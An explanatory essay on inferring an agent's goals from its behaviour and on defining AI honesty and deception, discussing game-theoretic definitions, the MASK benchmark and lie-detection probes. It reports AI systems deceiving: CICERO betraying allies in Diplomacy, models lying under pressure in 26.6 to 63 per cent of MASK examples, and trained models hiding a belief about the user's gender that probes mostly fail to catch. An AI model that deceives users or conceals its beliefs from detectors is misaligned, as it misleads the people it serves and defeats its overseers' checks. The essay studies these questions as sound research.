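It may not matter that several goals fit an agent's behaviour, because they may all have the same implications for what we want to know. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare how much ambiguity each kind of evidence leaves about the reward function with how much is acceptable for each use of it. Most kinds of evidence are good enough if we only want to reproduce an agent's best policy in the same environment, but they may not be in a new one.

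Suppose a mouse can sit still, which is worth ½ to it, or press a lever, which delivers cheese half the time and an empty tray otherwise. From its behaviour, we work out that pressing the lever is worth 1 on average. Cheese may be worth 2 to the mouse and an empty tray 0. Or the mouse may dislike cheese and enjoy the click of the empty tray, so that the values are reversed. Either way the average is 1, and the mouse presses the lever. If someone repairs the lever so that it always delivers cheese, the first mouse will keep pressing and the second will sit still.

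Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, data from one environment doesn't constrain the average reward of any action whose outcome probabilities are different in a new environment. Their result doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action, but the observer would have to justify that assumption too.

The ambiguity between R and R′, by contrast, is harmless in every environment. Amin and Singh would say that reward functions that always lead to the same behaviour only represent the same incentives in different ways. If goals are defined by behaviour, the class of equivalent reward functions therefore fully describes the robot's goal.

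Someone who looks inside might disagree. One robot's memory could contain the numbers in R and another's the numbers in R′. Suppose engineers make both robots more patient by raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9. The first still stays at its charger. For the second, staying now brings a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, whereas leaving brings a single penalty of 4, so it moves to the hall and remains there. Cao and colleagues use such differences to prove that observing an agent under two discount factors also fixes its reward up to a constant. Because γ is part of the robot rather than its surroundings, whether an ambiguity is harmless can depend on whether we count changes to the agent itself as new situations.

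### The goal and the planner

All these results assume that we know how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption, because people make systematic mistakes. They described an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the agent's behaviour if

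p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them fit, since a planner may ignore the reward and always produce π. The planner can also be the exact opposite of a rational one. If −p is the planner that treats every reward R as p would treat −R, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A chess player who wants to win and always finds the best move will play exactly like one who wants to lose and always picks the move least likely to achieve that. We couldn't tell them apart by watching more games, because both would make the same move in every position. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help, since a coach would suggest strong moves to a player they believed wanted to win and blunders to one they believed wanted to lose.

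### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They found three pairs that are about as simple as any that fit:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and produces π.
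- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whichever action brings the most reward immediately.
- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whichever action brings the least reward immediately.

A program for any of these pairs needs a description of π and a few extra lines. No pair that fits π can have a much shorter program, because applying the planner to the reward gives π. This holds even for a chess program that really searches for winning moves, because the first pair on the list can contain the same search, much as a device hypothesis could contain a general planner.

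The planner-reward pair we would consider correct for a human being probably takes longer to describe than the simplest pairs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's goals and planning would have to include the fact that this is a mistake and how large it is. The policy alone doesn't contain that information, and people from different cultures judge such cases differently. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture because nobody has an exact definition of a reasonable pair. But even if the correct pair were among the simplest, reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward would give another pair of about the same length.

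Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours the planner that ignores its reward. We could invent a programming language that describes the correct pair of planner and reward in one symbol, but we would first have to know which pair is correct.

### Assuming some rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

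Most methods for inferring a goal from behaviour assume that the agent is optimal, or nearly so with random errors. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications. If a chess player loses her queen to the same trap in every game, a method that allows only for random errors may infer that losing the queen is one of her goals.

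An assumption of rationality is easier to defend as part of a definition of "goal". On Dennett's view, to want something is to behave in ways that make sense for someone who wants it. By this definition, a player who always plays brilliantly cannot want to lose, because nothing she does would make sense for someone who did. The definition deals well with perfect irrationality, but it works less well for ordinary people, whose behaviour may make equally good sense under several combinations of goals and biases.

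Examining a system's internal reasoning can also help identify its goal. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. If she wants his money, she has probably worked out from the cards that she will win. If she is in love with him and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she has probably judged from his confidence that she will lose.

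One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below one half. We could tell the programs apart by reading them, but only if we knew that the variable called "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain have no labels.

Even a system's inner organisation may not settle whether it wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Suppose we look inside a chess computer and find that it gives each position a number, lower when its own side is stronger, and always moves towards the lowest number it can find. We could call the number a cost and say the computer competently tries to win, or call it a reward and say the computer wants to lose but is very bad at it. Lewis's method favours the first description if the theory of mind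 includes the common view that agents tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. That view is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

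## Whether honesty can be defined without looking inside

We could ask Alice why she called, but her answer would help only if she were honest. Honesty is harder to define by relations than a goal is, because it depends on both what someone says and what they believe, and we have to define each before we can compare them.

On the most common philosophical definition, a person lies if she says something she believes is false and intends her listener to accept it as true. Defining honesty by behaviour alone therefore requires behavioural accounts of belief and intention, as well as a decision about what counts as a machine saying something.

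### Honesty, accuracy and deception

Suppose a dealer's chatbot answers questions about used cars, and a buyer asks whether a certain car has ever crashed. The chatbot's honesty depends on whether its answer matches what it believes. Its accuracy depends on whether that belief matches the facts. Whether it deceives the buyer depends on what the buyer ends up believing. These can come apart:

- Sincere mistake: the chatbot's records show no crash and it says so, but the records are wrong.
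- Misleading truth: the records show a crash last year. The chatbot replies that the first owner drove the car for six years without a scratch. This is true, but the buyer concludes that the car has never crashed.
- Unbelieved lie: the records show a crash and the chatbot denies it, but the buyer has noticed the fresh paint and doesn't believe the denial.
- Accidentally true lie: the records wrongly show a crash, the chatbot denies it, and the buyer believes the denial.

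Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. Such a test would fail the chatbot for its sincere mistake and pass it for the lie that happened to be true. It would also make more capable models look more honest just because they know more.

### The war game

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) defines deception in terms of behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions and applies them to two small games. The setting is a structural causal game, a causal graph with decisions and utilities for several agents.

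An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if it would no longer mind switching to some other policy once that outcome was certain to happen anyway. A signaller S then deceives a target T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
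2. T believes the proposition, which is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

In the war game, a defender is strong with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise weak. The defender knows which, but the attacker doesn't. The defender either defends or retreats, and the attacker sees this and decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone.

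The defender does best by always defending, and the attacker by attacking only if the defender retreats. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The payoffs give these scores for the defender:

| Defender's policy | Attacker's policy | Strong | Weak | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defend | Attack if it retreats | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreat if weak | Attack if it retreats | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
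| Always defend | Never attack | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreat if weak | Never attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Suppose the defender is weak and defends anyway. The attacker holds back, as it would if it had observed that the defender was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed a weak defender, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender also intends to prevent the attack, because it would prefer the honest policy if the attacker never attacked, as the last two rows show.

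The third clause requires that the defender not believe it is strong. The defender acts as it would if it had observed that it was strong, but it would have acted the same way if it had observed that it was weak. It therefore doesn't believe it is strong, and all three clauses hold. Sahbane and colleagues write here that the defender doesn't believe it is weak, which is also true on their definition but isn't what the clause requires.

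This is an odd result, since the defender has observed that it is weak. By this definition, it has no belief about its own strength because its strength makes no difference to what it does. The bluff is deceptive, but it doesn't contradict anything the defender believes. If we change the game so that the attacker never attacks, the defender retreats when weak and defends when strong, so by the same definition it now believes that it is weak. A behavioural definition of belief gives more sensible answers if it also covers what the agent would do in other situations.

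The attacker's beliefs depend on its choices in the same way. An attacker that is too timid to ever attack has no belief about the defender's strength, so nobody can deceive it about that.

These definitions take "observes", "decision" and "utility" as given and mention nothing inside either player, so a lookup table could deceive another lookup table if both had entries for the altered games. The definitions are also exact enough that Sahbane and colleagues could write a program that checks the clauses in every possible situation and rejects deceptive policies during training. With this check, the defender learned to retreat when weak, which lowers its score by 0.1 points on average.

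They compared the program that checked for deception with a simpler method, which prevents the signaller from learning to influence the target at all. The simpler method worked in the war game but failed in a second game, where a signaller can score only by affecting another player's bet. The signaller learned nothing useful with that method, but it learned to report honestly with the program that checked for deception. Both games are tiny, and checking every situation might take too long in a realistic one.

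### What the speaker intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of intention. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

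Their main condition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with certain outcomes fixed as π would have made them

The outcomes must also form a minimal set, so that side effects don't count. For the weak defender, the outcome is that the attacker holds back, and the condition is 2.9 ≤ 3.0.

In this version, the utilities and probabilities come from the agent's own view of the world. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know it was his uncle.

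Since it is hard to examine an AI system's view of the world, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once we make that outcome certain. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its real surroundings and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. An agent with false beliefs, like Louis, will usually fail the first condition. The proof therefore doesn't justify replacing beliefs with behaviour in the cases where the two definitions are most likely to disagree.

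They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and when the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. Under the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple", which seems right.

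In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, but the extra sentence probably just alerted the model to what it was translating. In a conversation, we can usually make an outcome certain only by telling the model about it, and what we tell it may change its behaviour for other reasons.

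### Definitions without intention

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception without addressing whether machines have beliefs or intentions. Under its definition, an AI system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. One of its examples is CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection against any such invasion. CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because the plan came before the promise.

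A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), adapts a definition from research on animal signals. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver's response can benefit the signaller, is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and rests on a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own.

The table shows how the definitions classify the four answers about the car, assuming that a sale benefits the chatbot and that the chatbot's records affect what it does.

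| Case | A lie? | Deception by the war game's clauses? | Systematic production of false beliefs? | Deceptive signal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere mistake | No | No | Only if such mistakes regularly serve some other aim | No |
| Misleading truth | No | Yes | Yes, if it is a regular practice | Yes |
| Unbelieved lie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accidentally true lie | Yes | No | No | Yes |

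Park and colleagues count some sincere mistakes as deception. They count language models as deceptive for repeating common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, on the grounds that the models learned to imitate human writing instead of pursuing the truth. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce harm, since readers are misinformed whatever the model believes. But it puts a model that has learned a falsehood in the same category as one that hides what it knows.

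Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't require intention, but its last condition still refers to the signaller's belief. Elsewhere in the survey they describe deception as producing false beliefs, which would classify the accidentally true lie differently. We could drop the signaller's belief by comparing the receiver's belief only with the facts, but a sincere mistake that helped to sell the car would then count as deceptive.

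They also propose three signs that a false statement is part of a strategy: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. For example, we would suspect a strategy if the chatbot falsely denied crashes mainly for the cars that earned it the most commission. These signs are all relations between a system and its surroundings, so we can look for them without examining the system's internals.

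A chatbot that denied every crash without checking its records is harder to classify. By the war game's definition, it wouldn't believe its denials, so it would deceive the buyer whenever the car had crashed and the buyer believed the denial. Chen and colleagues would count such indifference to the truth as deception only if the chatbot benefited from it reliably and not by coincidence.

We can define deception without referring to the speaker's beliefs, although the definition will then include some sincere mistakes. But a chatbot can avoid deceiving anyone without being honest, because it might never answer or might tell lies that nobody believes. An honest answer is one that matches what the speaker believes, so a definition of honesty has to refer to those beliefs.

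### Comparing answers with and without pressure

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues infers what a model believes from its answers when it has no obvious reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same proposition. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some prompts ask the model to defend a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics or continue a draft that contains false claims.

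The researchers ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief, so it can't count as lying. Otherwise, it counts as lying if its reply under pressure contradicts the neutral answers. A second language model works out which answer each reply gives. When people checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4 per cent of the time.

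Well-known models available in early 2025 lied in 26.6 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 per cent (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but generally less honest. The rank correlations with computing power were 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, so a model that always refused to answer would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't lie in 73.4 per cent of examples, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded the question, refused to answer or had no consistent belief in at least 27 per cent of examples.

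MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as dishonest, not true statements that mislead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that another benchmark, Liars' Bench, also includes strategic omissions and evasion through irrelevant truths. MASK doesn't separately test whether a model intends to deceive, because its pressure prompts supply that intention. If a user asks for a false press statement, the model that writes it may have no aim of its own to mislead the public.

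The MASK test defines belief by behaviour, but it doesn't define "pressure", so somebody has to decide which questions are neutral. If a model told the same falsehood with and without pressure, the test would count it as an honest mistake. One check is to ask the model afterwards, without the pressure, whether it lied. GPT-4o's answers agreed with the MASK results in 83.6 per cent of cases, but a model that lied consistently could also lie when asked this question.

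Newer results suggest that the score doesn't capture everything we might mean by honesty. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no statistically significant relationship between the MASK scores of 12 models that process both images and text and how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and a model that is good at bluffing in a game may still be honest when the stakes are real.

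### Looking for lies inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity as it answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, depending on the method. So internal activity affects how honest the model's answers are, although the experiment still measured honesty by those answers.

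A lie detector has to recognise individual lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests four detectors. Two are probes that read the tested model's internal activity. The third uses the probabilities the model gives to possible answers to follow-up questions, and the fourth is a language model that reads the reasoning the tested model writes before it answers.

They first instructed 31 models to lie or tell the truth about trivia questions. All four detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something without any instruction to lie. Some of these assumed that the user was a woman. They used the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but claimed not to know when the user asked whether they thought the user was a man or a woman.

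The detectors that didn't read the written reasoning did much worse on these models. When the researchers instructed the original models to lie, these detectors had a median accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. On the trained models, the older probe scored 0.52, the answer-probability method 0.50, and the new probe 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

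So the written reasoning often indicated a lie when the probes detected little or nothing. The probes may have learned to recognise something other than lying. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) points out that if honest and deceptive examples differ only in the instructions the model receives, a probe can learn the style those instructions produce. Or a model may have learned to write certain sentences in its reasoning without believing them. The French translation is evidence against this, because the assumption about the user affected what the model did in another task.

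Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is circular. To test a lie detector, researchers need statements that they know the speaker believes are false, but establishing what the speaker believes is already a form of lie detection. For trivia, Cooney and colleagues used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answers as evidence of belief. A probe trained on such examples uses the model's internal states, but the labels it is trained on come from the model's behaviour.

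Looking inside a system might justify calling a statement a lie when behaviour alone would not. Suppose a model denies knowing the user's gender, and an outer filter rewrites every reply that would reveal it, including gendered word endings in French. The combined system behaves exactly like one that doesn't know. Under a behavioural definition, it therefore has no belief about the user's gender, and its denial isn't a lie. But if the model inside the filter still uses the information to work out its replies, it can count as having the belief and lying under a definition by inner roles. Calling the denial a lie would then be justified by how the parts inside affect one another, not by what they are made of.

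### Whether a chatbot says anything

Honesty also requires a statement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models never make one. If they are right, a chatbot can be neither honest nor dishonest, however we define belief.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with an ambiguous sentence, "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this after seeing a cricket bat in the window and mistaking it for the animal. Everyone around her assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. They extend this to language in general. A sound or mark could mean anything, and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply. For instance, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English.

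They don't require Sita to think about any of this. An implicit intention is enough, by which they mean a link between an inner concept and what she says. They think language models lack such links, because the models process numbers that stand for fragments of text and learn only to predict the next fragment. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket.

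That is true only of the first step. Later steps combine the numbers for "bat" with those for the surrounding words, so the results differ between the two texts. This weakens one reason for thinking the model can't have two concepts, though it doesn't prove that it has them. Their requirement is again about inner organisation, so a machine with the right links between concepts and words could meet it.

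Others argue that the outputs have meaning even without such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen compare a language model to Lucy, who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except a false claim she read on a website. She can still talk about Peano, because she learned the name from people who use it for him, and a model learns its words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do, because if Lucy gave the name to her pet aardvark, she would no longer be talking about the mathematician.

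Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source for a bank's chatbot, it would be talking about him whenever it told another Muhammad his credit score.

Piantadosi and Hill appeal to conceptual role semantics, which says that a model could mean "and" by the word "and" if it used the word in the usual pattern of inferences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical switch can have the same pattern, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false". This resembles Newman's objection, and we can make the usual repair by letting the roles include some connection to the world. But critics will then ask whether training on text provides that connection.

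Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, whose copies have meaning although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves what the author meant, while a language model responds only to statistical patterns. If a community wrote the same sentences as English speakers but meant something different by them, a model trained on its texts would produce the same outputs as a model trained on English. Someone who agrees with Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this but say that the two models would still mean different things, because they learned their words from different communities.

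Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a chatbot's output by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. People can be misled in the same way, so Park and colleagues' definition still applies. The war game is also unaffected, since its signals are military moves, not sentences.

A definition of honesty needs a way to determine what a chatbot says, and it could use how a competent reader would understand the words. MASK already does roughly this by using another language model to identify the proposition each reply commits the speaker to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the meaning comes from the reader. Even then, we could distinguish a chatbot that denies a crash shown in its own records from one whose records are wrong.
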